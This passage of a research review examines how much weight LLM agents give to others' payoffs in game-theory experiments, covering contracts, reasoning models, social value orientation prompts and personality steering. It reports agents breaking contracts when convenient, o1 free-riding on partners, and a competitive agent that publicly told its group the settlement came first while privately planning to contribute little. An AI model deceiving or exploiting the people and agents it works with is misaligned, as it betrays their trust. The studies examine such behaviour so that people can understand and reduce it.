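| Prisoner's dilemma | enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
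| Stag hunt | none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt | unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt | enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

Some of these averages depend on a single model. The 9.2 per cent for unprompted agents in the prisoner's dilemma comes almost entirely from GPT-4o, which scored 44 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 2 per cent and the other three scored zero. The 10.4 per cent for selfish agents with an unenforced contract comes entirely from GPT-5.4 Mini. In the stag hunt without contracts, the selfish version of Gemma scored 57 per cent, while no other selfish model reached 9 per cent.

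Selfish agents with enforced contracts mostly cooperated, in 82 per cent of cases in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 per cent in the stag hunt. Most of their shortfall therefore comes from low effort, as the theory predicts. But the score makes this shortfall look larger than it is in points. In the table above, if one of two cooperating players makes little effort, welfare drops from 32 to 31, yet the game counts as a complete failure. The score also requires both players to choose high-effort cooperation. If each did so independently 62 per cent of the time, only 38 per cent of games would succeed. Measured in points, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 per cent of what prosocial agents earned without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 per cent in the stag hunt.

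The best evidence for the theory is the contrast with the 2×2 games, which have no hidden effort. Under enforced contracts, Huang and colleagues found a cooperation gap of 60 percentage points in the 4×4 prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the 4×4 stag hunt. The gap was 16 points in both 2×2 games, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hidden effort is probably the main reason for the difference, but the 4×4 games also had four options instead of two, and another model had rewritten their stories to include effort. A 4×4 game in which contracts could refer to effort would separate these explanations.

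Other experiments also suggest that selfish LLM agents can cooperate when an enforcer can observe what they do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that six models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas. Contracts did much to restore cooperation, and so did mediators, which are third parties to whom players can delegate their choice. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a market of 18 LLM agents and told each to care only about its own utility, so that an instruction to help the group could not explain any cooperation. Mediation worked best among the arrangements they compared. The most effective attack on it lowered honest agents' utility by 13.3 per cent, but trade did not collapse. Defection was easy to detect in this market because the software recorded every trade in which an agent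 took the goods without delivering its own.

### How much comes from the prompts

The prosocial prompt corresponds to a weight of 1, the top of the lambda scale, and it is easy to follow. The 4×4 prompt lists both players' points for every outcome, so an agent only has to add them up and find the highest total. In the worked table, cooperating with high effort gives the highest total whatever B does, so the agent does not have to predict its partner's choice.

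The same is true of the 4×4 stag hunts, because Huang and colleagues kept only payoffs where switching from defection to cooperation always raises welfare. This excludes stag hunts like the one Peysakhovich and Lerer used, where even a player with a weight of 1 should forage if its partner forages. The prosocial scores near 100 per cent therefore show that these models can follow an instruction to maximise a total, but they are weak evidence of what a model with a moderate weight would do. In the worked game, a weight of 0.5 is below the threshold of 2/3, so mutual high-effort cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

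The apparent benefit of the prosocial prompt depends heavily on whether one compares prosocial agents with agents prompted to be selfish or with unprompted agents. With enforced contracts in the 4×4 prisoner's dilemma, prosocial agents scored 61 percentage points higher than selfish agents but only about 13 points higher than unprompted ones. In the stag hunt, the differences were 66 and 15 points. The comparison with selfish agents is relevant if companies tell their agents to maximise profit. For agents without such an instruction, an enforced contract already achieves most of what the prosocial prompt does. Without a contract, however, prosocial agents scored much higher than even unprompted agents, by 90 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 72 in the stag hunt.

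An unenforced contract raised unprompted agents' score in the prisoner's dilemma from 9.2 to 88.7 per cent, although it changes no payoffs and could not mention effort. This is surprising because a selfish player should ignore an unenforced promise, and the lambda that Huang and colleagues estimated from unprompted play in the 2×2 games was close to zero for four of the five models. The wording of the prompt may be part of the explanation. One example in the paper repeats the agreement and then adds "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", which is close to an instruction to cooperate.

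LLM agents break their promises in some settings. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), they negotiated longer contracts with conditions attached and broke them when convenient. Huang and colleagues also gave Grok 4.1 Fast a fixed contract in the 2×2 games and varied only whether the prompt described the contract as enforced. Grok violated the contract in 4 per cent of cases with that description and in 27 per cent without it.

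The low score of unprompted agents without a contract also depends on how the prompt presents the game. The original *GT-HarmBench* scenarios describe the outcomes in words. Cobben and colleagues found that two copies of the same model both cooperated in 47 per cent of these prisoner's dilemmas, averaged over 15 models, with a range from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best outcomes by about 11 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both players. When the prompt contained only the payoff table, mutual cooperation between copies of Claude 4.5 Opus in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98 per cent to zero. Huang and colleagues included numerical payoffs in every prompt to steer the models towards rational behaviour, and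 they tested no Claude model. A different set of models and a prompt without numbers could have given a much higher baseline.

### When only one agent is prosocial

Both agents had the same prompt in all these games, so a prosocial agent never played against a selfish one. The theory makes a similar simplification by giving all players the same lambda. Two further theorems offer prosocial agents little protection against a selfish partner, although they seem reassuring.

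The first theorem concerns games in which the best outcome is already an equilibrium among selfish players. Huang and colleagues prove that it remains an equilibrium for any lambda of zero or more. A player who departs from it cannot raise its own payoff, because the outcome is an equilibrium, and cannot raise welfare, because welfare is already at its maximum, so it cannot raise any combination of the two. They state the result for players who are about equally prosocial, but the argument applies to each player separately, so it also holds when only one of them is prosocial. Mutual cooperation in a 2×2 stag hunt therefore remains an equilibrium when only one player cares about the other. The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where the best outcome is not an equilibrium among selfish players.

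The second theorem concerns individual benefit. In a strict dilemma, every agent earns more at the best outcome than when everyone defects. In the worked table, each gets 16 points instead of 4. But if A maximises the total and B is selfish, A cooperates with high effort and B defects with high effort. A then gets −2 and B gets 28. Welfare is 26, compared with 8 for two selfish agents, but A would have got 4 by being selfish.

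The owners of these agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own if each can choose whether to deploy a selfish or a prosocial agent. Each gets 16 if both deploy prosocial agents, but each does better with a selfish one whatever the other chooses. Tewolde and colleagues raise the related concern that prosocial prompts and training work only if users or model providers adopt them, and that real-world incentives may lead them to do otherwise.

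Mixed pairs do worse even when the agents aren't told what to value. The prompts in *GT-HarmBench* contain no information about who the opponent is, so Cobben and colleagues could pair choices that different models had already made. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was on average 13 percentage points lower in these mixed pairs than when each model played a copy of itself. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the most cooperative model, it was 44 points lower.

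Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and suggest that agents could verify each other's prosociality before they cooperate. Enforced contracts can also limit the damage. If a contract compels both players in the worked game to cooperate, a selfish B can reduce its effort but cannot defect. A then gets 13 points instead of −2, and B gets 18 instead of 28. Without enforcement, B could still defect. Prosocial agents therefore have good reason to want an enforced contract with a selfish partner, even if they would need none among themselves. In the workshop poster *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, including Huang, likewise argue that individually aligned agents do not necessarily form a cooperative society.

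## What weight models show without being told

Researchers can estimate an agent's prosocial weight, lambda, from its choices, without telling it what to value. Huang and colleagues did this with a logit quantal response equilibrium, a standard economic model in which players make mistakes, but are less likely to make those that lose them more utility. They rejected the simplest method, which is to find the lambda whose best responses match the observed choices most often, for two reasons. Best responses cannot explain why the same model can choose differently when it plays the same game again. They also switch abruptly at the threshold, so the quality of the fit jumps at some values of lambda and stays flat between them.

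### Fitting a weight to noisy choices

For a game with two actions, the model gives

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × D))

D is the extra utility the agent expects from cooperating instead of defecting, where utility is its own payoff plus lambda times welfare. Beta measures how closely the agent's choices follow this utility. With a beta of 0 the agent chooses at random, and with a very high beta it almost always picks the action with higher expected utility. In equilibrium, each player's expectation about its partner is correct.

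In the retail scenario, with payoffs of 9, 5, 0 and −5, Huang and colleagues' procedure first divides every payoff by 9, the largest in absolute size, so that games with different stakes can share one beta. If two copies of a model each cooperate with probability p, then

D = [p × (6 × lambda − 4) + (1 − p) × (4 × lambda − 5)] / 9

With a beta of 2, a selfish agent cooperates 26 per cent of the time, purely by mistake, and an agent with a lambda of 1 cooperates 53 per cent of the time. A model that cooperates in 75 per cent of its games could be very prosocial but erratic (a lambda of 4.37 and a beta of 0.5) or moderately prosocial and consistent (a lambda of 1.13 and a beta of 5), because both combinations produce that rate.

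A second game, in which a player who cooperates loses 3 points and its partner gains 4, can tell the two apart. The erratic agent would cooperate 54 per cent of the time and the consistent one only 9 per cent. The full estimation uses all the games at once to find the lambda and beta that make the observed choices most probable.

### Estimates for five models

Huang and colleagues applied the method to their 2×2 games, using only play without a contract or instructions about what to value. They allowed lambda to range from 0 to 10. They calculated the intervals by repeating the estimation on 300 random resamples of the games.

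| Model | Lambda (95% interval) | Equivalent w | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 (3.28 to 10) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.91) | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 (0 to 0.36) | 0.10 (0 to 0.26) | 4.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 | 2.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 (0 to 0.05) | 0 (0 to 0.05) | 7.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (0 to 0.20) | 0 (0 to 0.17) | 9.63 |

GPT-4o cooperated in 75 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Noise alone cannot explain this, because a selfish player's D is always negative in this game, so it would cooperate less than half the time at any beta. But GPT-4o's beta is so low that its predicted choices depend mainly on beta times lambda, and a higher lambda with a lower beta fits almost as well. When Huang and colleagues extended the search for lambda to 20, the upper end of the interval moved to 20 too. They therefore treat 4.10 as a lower bound on lambda, although the interval starts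 at 3.28. The uncertainty is smaller when expressed as w, since every lambda above 3.28 corresponds to a weight between 0.77 and 1.

GPT-5.4's weight is too small to matter in most of the games discussed so far. Even the upper end of its interval, 0.26, is well below the 0.4 needed in the retail scenario when the partner cooperates. It would be enough in the three-player public goods game with the high factor, where the threshold is 0.02.

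The interval for GPT-5.4 Mini looks perfectly precise only because lambda could not go below zero. A negative lambda would have fitted its choices better, as if it preferred its partner to earn less. But the model may look more competitive than it is, because a stag hunt can have several equilibria. The estimation procedure always starts from even odds and settles on one of them, and the model may be playing a different one.

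### Reasoning models and free-riding

GPT-4o was also the only one of the five models that did not reason at length before answering, and Huang and colleagues attribute its unusual behaviour to this. Two studies from 2025 had already found that reasoning models cooperate less.

In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the four conventional models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average and never gave 5 or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave 5 or fewer 69 per cent of the time, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 tokens and gave 5 or fewer 51 per cent of the time.

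These contributions don't translate directly into a weight, because even a selfish agent may have reason to contribute in the group that allowed punishments and rewards. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B joined this group at least 97 per cent of the time, and o1-mini only 28 per cent. More reasoning did not always mean smaller contributions. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high setting had only one run. At the low and medium settings, it kept contributing about half its tokens whatever happened, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a weighted sum.

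Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, better isolated the effect of reasoning by changing how a single model reached its decision. GPT-4o played a one-shot, four-player public goods game in which contributions were doubled and shared equally, giving a threshold weight of 1/3. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

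They also compared three conventional models with reasoning models from the same companies, again with 100 trials per game. One of the games was the dictator game, in which a player divides an endowment between itself and a passive recipient.

| Conventional model → reasoning model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
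| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → Flash-Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |

DeepSeek-V3 defected in almost every prisoner's dilemma without any extended reasoning, so a model that doesn't reason at length is not necessarily cooperative. The six newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, but newer models are not uniformly selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Reasoning therefore seems to matter within a model family, but the company's training probably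 matters at least as much.

When Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups for ten rounds, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them. But groups earned less the more o1 agents they contained, from an average of 3,932 points with four GPT-4o agents to 740 with four o1 agents. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less and less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. With two of each, cooperation fell from about 58 per cent to below 50. An agent with a fixed weight on others' payoffs would not have adjusted like this, because in this game the cost and benefit of a contribution don't depend on what the others do.

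### Less concern or closer attention to the points

The fall in cooperation could mean that reasoning lowers a model's prosocial weight (lambda), or that it makes the model follow the stated payoffs more closely (a higher beta). These changes have different effects in the quantal response model. The erratic agent from the worked example, with a lambda of 4.37 and a beta of 0.5, cooperates 75 per cent of the time. If reasoning only raised its beta to 5, it would cooperate almost always. An agent that cares about its partner should cooperate more once it calculates carefully, so the quantal response model can explain a large fall only as a lower lambda.

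But this assumes that the agent was already weighing payoffs. A model may cooperate without weighing them, because its training data and feedback favour cooperative answers. If reasoning leads the model to choose by calculating its own points instead, the estimated lambda falls even though the model never gave its partner's points any weight.

Some cooperation also seems to come from poor arithmetic. In one explanation that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote, Llama-3.3-70B justified giving all 20 tokens by claiming that this would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. With all seven agents in one pool, a contributor gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it gives. Llama also mentioned possible rewards from other agents, so its decision may not have been a mistake, but it was not clearly altruistic.

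In the dictator game, the player doesn't have to predict anyone's choice, and each point it gives away is worth one point to the recipient. An agent that maximises a weighted sum should therefore give nothing if its weight on the recipient's points is below 1. Yet o1 gave away 42 per cent on average, but contributed nothing in 80 per cent of public goods games, where a weight of 1/3 would have been enough. No single weight fits both results. A preference for fairly equal divisions fits the dictator game better, and it evidently persisted through much of the reasoning. The other two reasoning models gave less than o1, but still more than a quarter of the endowment.

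The way the model was asked to reason may also have mattered. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o generate its own list of steps, and one five-step list ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, which introduced a selfish goal before the final decision. The reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested cooperated almost perfectly when the prompt told them to maximise the group's total, so they could take their partner's points into account. The most plausible explanation is that reasoning models treat their own points as the goal unless instructed otherwise. In a one-shot game, this has the same practical effect as giving the partner's points a weight near zero.

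### Multiplying the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not affect an agent that always chooses its best action, but it can affect a noisy one. In the logit formula, payoffs ten times larger have the same effect as a beta ten times higher, so the agent should choose more consistently. Huang and colleagues removed this effect by putting all games on a common scale, which is reasonable only if the size of the numbers doesn't affect the models' choices.

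The size of the payoffs does affect cooperation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had each of five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. They described the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and told each agent to minimise its own total. They multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

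| Model | Lowest cooperation rate across scales | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Noise does not convincingly explain the largest changes. In a one-shot version of this game, the cooperation rate of an agent with fixed preferences should move further from 50 per cent as the stakes rise, but should not cross it. Grok's did, since it mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. In the repeated game, cooperation can also be a strategy for avoiding later penalties, but that incentive doesn't depend on the scale of the stakes either.

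The biggest changes occurred at or below the original stakes. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle small decimals differently because they are rarer in text. The story and the assigned personality may also influence the agent by an amount that does not grow with the penalties. Models could also be reflecting a company's training methods, or reproducing a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. An estimated lambda therefore describes a model's play with payoffs written in a particular way, and a designer who changes the units may get different behaviour.

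### From one game to another

A prosocial weight is most useful if it predicts what an agent will do in a new situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether it does with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played a public goods game, a game in which contributing too little risks a collective loss, and a game about a shared resource that can collapse. Each partner followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so the models did not have to guess how their partners would act.

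In one study, the utility function includes weights on the partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. The researchers estimated these preferences together with several kinds of imperfect decision-making, such as random choices, a tendency to repeat the last action, and planning only one round ahead. If a model leaves these out, short-sightedness can look like selfishness. An agent that takes too much from a shared resource may not care about its partner, or it may have ignored the next round.

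Abels and colleagues found that a model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Preferences estimated from a separate set of 15 choice tests, ten established (including tasks based on social value orientation) and five of their own, did not consistently predict play in the games. Choices in one game therefore predicted choices in another better than the questionnaire-style tests did, but the inferred weights still varied between games. Most of the agents had instructions about what to value, so the result is weaker evidence about the weights of unprompted models.

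Some published weights measure something other than prosocial utility. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), agents chose among nine locations where a higher reward came with a greater risk of attack by a predator. They played 120 rounds alone and then 60 in pairs. In the paired rounds, each agent predicted its partner's choice and made its own, the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices, and both received the same reward or loss. All 800 agents in the main comparison ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold. The agents gave their partners an average weight of 0.21, compared with 0.34 for 764 human participants, and 42 per cent of the agents had a weight of zero or less.

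This weight is on the location the agent expects its partner to choose, not on the partner's payoff. Since both always received the same points, a positive weight on the partner's points would not change which location was best. The estimate therefore measures how far an agent accommodates its partner's attitude to risk. Llama-3.3-70B gave its partner less weight than people did here. But in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, it contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 in the human experiment that their design was based on.

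Even within one game, the weight can change from round to round. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two agents running on Gemini Pro act as competing firms that each choose a quantity to produce. A firm earns its quantity times the difference between 15 and total production. Two selfish firms would produce 5 units each, while 3.75 each gives the highest joint profit. Setting aside a separate term that pulls the two quantities together, the weight that makes a firm's choice optimal is

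w = (15 − 2 × own quantity − other's quantity) / other's quantity

In the first round both agents produced 5, so their weights were 0. In the second, one agent cut production to 4 while the other stayed at 5, so the agent that cut had a weight of (15 − 8 − 5) / 5 = 0.4. By the fifth round both produced 3.75 and had weights of 1. When the experimenters then made one agent's opponent raise its production, that agent's weight fell to 0, and it returned to 1 after the opponent cut back. The weight fell again towards the end, to 0.6 in the ninth round and 0 in the tenth.

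A weight that disappears in the last round fits a selfish agent that cooperates only to secure future cooperation. Yao and colleagues also told agents in a companion game to match cooperation and punish exploitation, so some of this reciprocity may come from the prompt. In a repeated game, an estimate that leaves out such strategies will count them as concern for the other player. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using one-shot games.

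## Asking a model for a particular degree of concern

Huang and colleagues prompted agents to use a weight of 0 or 1, but in some games a weight in between works better. In the retail scenario, an agent with a weight of 0.5 behaves like a conditional cooperator, while an agent with a weight of 1 also engages with a rival that imposes. A designer who wants conditional cooperation there needs a prompt that sets the weight fairly precisely.

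### Giving the model a character

In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) asked three versions of GPT-3.5 to play different characters. They wrote three descriptions for each of four types of agent, such as "a cunning strategist" for a selfish agent and "a selfless philanthropist" for an altruistic one. A control group had a neutral description or none. The agents played a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 against scripted partners, and a one-shot dictator game.

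| Character | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The averages fall in the expected order, but they vary more gradually than the individual choices. In the dictator game, the agents nearly always gave either nothing or half, so the character mainly changed how often they gave half. The difference between altruistic and cooperative characters in that game was not statistically significant.

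Phelps and Russell expected altruistic agents to keep cooperating with partners that exploited them. The two older versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated less with defectors, but the newest, from November 2023, cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every kind of partner. In a one-shot version of this game, an agent must put a weight of at least 0.75 on its partner's payoff to cooperate with a defector, but only 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator. The altruistic prompt therefore made the newest version behave roughly like an agent with a high fixed weight, which keeps cooperating even when its partner exploits it.

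### Giving the model a score

A social value orientation (SVO) specifies a degree of concern, which a character does not. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave eight models the SVO results of real people and had the models play the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns deciding whether to take or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. When a player takes, the game ends, and that player gets three quarters of the pot while the other gets the rest.

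The game has six turns. If the last player passes, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 points each in the "fair-end" version. In both versions, a selfish player who expects its partner to be selfish too, and reasons backwards from the end, chooses "take" on the first turn.

The game suits a test of intermediate weights because the threshold changes from turn to turn. Suppose a player expects its partner to take on the next turn. If it passes on the first turn, it gets 20 points instead of 30 and its partner gets 60 instead of 10, so the threshold weight is 10/50, or 0.2. The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

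| Turn | Taker gets | Other player gets | Weight needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 6 (fair-end) | 180 | 60 | 0.50 |

An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore pass in turns 1 and 2 and take in turn 3. In turn 6 of the zero-end version, any agent with a weight of 0 or more should take, because passing leaves both players with nothing.

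The human data came from an earlier experiment with 164 people in the zero-end game and 162 in the fair-end game. Their answers to the six Slider items formed 56 different profiles. For each profile, the prompt listed the options and the choices in that profile, stated the resulting angle and category, and told the model to act accordingly. The researchers recorded the model's probability of taking at each turn and weighted the profiles by how common they were among the participants.

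They then measured the average gap between the models' and the human players' probabilities of taking. Without a profile, the gap was 0.32 in the zero-end game and 0.46 in the fair-end game. With profiles, it fell to 0.24 and 0.28. The average improvement per model was 25 per cent in the zero-end game and 36 per cent in the fair-end game.

That is a real gain, but many models still matched people poorly. An agent that takes or passes at random fitted the human data better than six of the eight models in the zero-end game and three of the eight in the fair-end game. The best fit in the fair-end game came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which had less than a 23 per cent chance of passing a comprehension test on the rules, so a model can evidently resemble a human population without working out the payoffs correctly.

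The more important result for a designer is how play changed with the angle. On the third turn of the fair-end game, the curve that Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models gives a 78 per cent chance of taking at 0 degrees, 53 per cent at 22.5 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Individual models may not change this gradually, because the type of curve used is always smooth and averaging over models can hide abrupt changes in each. An agent that maximised a weighted sum would switch from taking to not taking at about 29 degrees if it expected its partner to take next.

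The last turn gives better evidence that the models applied the preference to the payoffs. In the fair-end game, where passing helps the other player, the chance of taking fell from 59 per cent at 0 degrees to 28 per cent at 45. In the zero-end game, where passing hurts both players, it rose slightly, from 90 to 93 per cent. If the models had simply treated "prosocial" as an instruction to pass, they would have passed more often in both games. However, the prompt contained the raw choices, the angle and the category together, so the experiment cannot show whether the angle itself had any effect.

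### From an angle to a category

Slumbers and colleagues gave their agents only an angle and an explanation of the scale. Five agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, played Port of Mars. In this game, a settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round, and nobody wins if it reaches zero. Each player has 10 units of time per round to spend on the settlement's health or on earning points. Some cards give a player points at the settlement's expense.

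The agent at −15 degrees, the lowest angle, spent about 3 units per round on the settlement and finished with an average of 10 points. It used the damaging cards 60 per cent of the time when it had the chance. The agent at 60 degrees, the highest angle, spent about 7 units per round, finished with an average of 4 points, and used the damaging cards 20 per cent of the time. Between these two angles, use of the cards did not fall steadily as the angle rose.

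The settlement survived in 81 per cent of games, well above the rate in recent experiments with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a prosocial tendency that the prompts "cannot fully override". The planning meeting before each round may also have helped, since survival fell to 71 per cent without it. Self-interest may explain part of the result too, because the competitive agent could not win if the settlement collapsed. Over nine rounds the settlement loses 225 points of health, so the players must restore more than 125, or about 2.8 units per player per round, before counting any accidents. The competitive agent contributed only slightly more than this.

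The agents' explanations suggest that they converted their assigned angle into a category. The prompt listed the four SVO categories and their boundaries, and one agent wrote that its angle of −15 degrees "classifies me as Competitive" before deciding to put its own gains first. On this scale, 0 and 15 degrees are both individualist, so an agent that decides by category has no reason to treat them differently.

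Settlements also depended on the generous agents, those with high angles, and collapsed when these agents contributed less. When the agent at −15 degrees was the leader, it told the group that the settlement's health came first but privately planned to contribute as little as possible. Groups survived less often when the leader had a high angle, perhaps because such an agent was already contributing nearly all it could.

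### Recovering the weights from choices

Abels and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a model adopts the weights it is given. They wrote 24 personas, 23 of which had exact target weights on money, inequality and an environmental outcome. The absolute values of these weights add up to 1, and a minus sign marks a preference for inequality. The partner's payoff received a share of 0, 0.5 or 1 of the weight on money. This share is *a* from the first section, so 0.5 means equal concern (w = 1), and 1 means that the agent places no direct value on its own payoff.

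The models saw these priorities only in words. The persona with equal concern, for instance, learned that an improvement in its own outcome "matters just as much to you" as an equivalent one for others. Abels and colleagues then estimated the weights from the models' choices in the three games and, separately, in the 15 choice tests. The averages for several targets were:

| Priority | Intended | Recovered from games | Recovered from choice tests |
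|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Inequality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

The personas matched extreme targets well, particularly in the games, but not intermediate ones. In the games, personas meant to put a third of their weight on money were almost indistinguishable on average from those meant to put half on it. The same instruction could also have different effects in different games. Personas meant to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a collective loss, but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

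Estimated and intended weights still correlated between 0.87 and 0.92 within each game. These correlations are weak evidence of accuracy, because many of the targets were extreme and a model can reach a high correlation by getting those right. The errors were also partly systematic, since behavioural models that used the estimated weights predicted choices in new scenarios better than those that used the intended weights.

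The prompts may cause some of the compression. One prompt says that a persona with half its weight on money "cares strongly" about its own well-being and the environment. Another says that a persona with a third of its weight on money cares "deeply" about its own well-being, equality and the environment. Only the number of priorities distinguishes a half from a third, so a person given these descriptions might not act on the intended weights either.

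The personas also leave out the weights that matter most for cooperation, which are those between selfishness and equal concern. Willis and colleagues found that every threshold lies in this range. In the public goods game with equal returns, the threshold varied from about 0.03 to 0.90 across scenarios, so an agent with equal concern and one that cares only about its partner would both contribute everything if only monetary payoffs mattered to them. Abels and colleagues could distinguish these two agents only by making a token worth more to one player than to the other. They showed that a prompt can move a model from one end of the scale to the other, but did not test whether a prompt can produce a weight of 0.5.

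Without a persona, the three models gave their partner's payoff almost no weight in the games but about as much weight as their own in the choice tests. A designer who checked only the tests might conclude that no prosocial prompt was needed.

### Greedy, selfless and agreeable agents

Models sometimes adopt an assigned role but play it mildly. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the proposer could make another offer, for up to five rounds, and both players got nothing if they never agreed. The prompts assigned each player a greedy, fair or selfless role.

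The agents chose strategies that matched these roles. Greedy proposers opened with a strategy they labelled greedy in 896 of 899 games, and selfless proposers chose a generous one in 740 of 899. Their offers were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues expected from research on people. The researchers' norm for a greedy proposer was 70 per cent or more of the money, but greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 per cent on average.

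Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes both greedy and selfless agents less extreme, although they did not compare them with models without it. Bargaining explains some of the gap for greedy agents, because the norm of 70 per cent applies to the first offer, whereas the 60 to 64 per cent is what proposers got after any concessions. A selfish proposer also has good reason to offer a fair amount if it expects the responder to reject anything less. But the opening offers of greedy and selfless agents were also further from their norms than those of fair agents, and bargaining cannot easily explain why a selfless agent gives away too little.

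Setting an agent's personality traits is another way to make it more prosocial. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) set each of the Big Five personality traits, one at a time, to its highest or lowest value and had the agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agreeableness, which covers compassion and trust, had the strongest effect on cooperation in every model, and the other four traits had little effect.

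Sakai and colleagues found that agreeableness made earlier models cooperate more but also made them easier to exploit, while later models cooperated more selectively, especially against exploitative opponents. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to Hedrih (2026) in *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others*. None of the models clearly exploited its opponents, which the researchers tentatively attribute to safety training.

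*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) reports the same trade-off when changing a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Steering models toward high agreeableness made them easier to exploit. When they could communicate before acting, it also made them lie less, whatever their opponent did.

Later models cooperate selectively, which is useful, but this does not come from a higher weight on the opponent's payoff, which would make them cooperate with defectors too. An agreeable agent that stops cooperating with a defector is also acting on something besides concern for others, such as reciprocity or an interest in its own later payoffs. Asking a model to be "agreeable" is therefore a poor substitute for giving it a numerical weight, because the model is left to decide how kindly to treat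 a defector.

### Degrees or types

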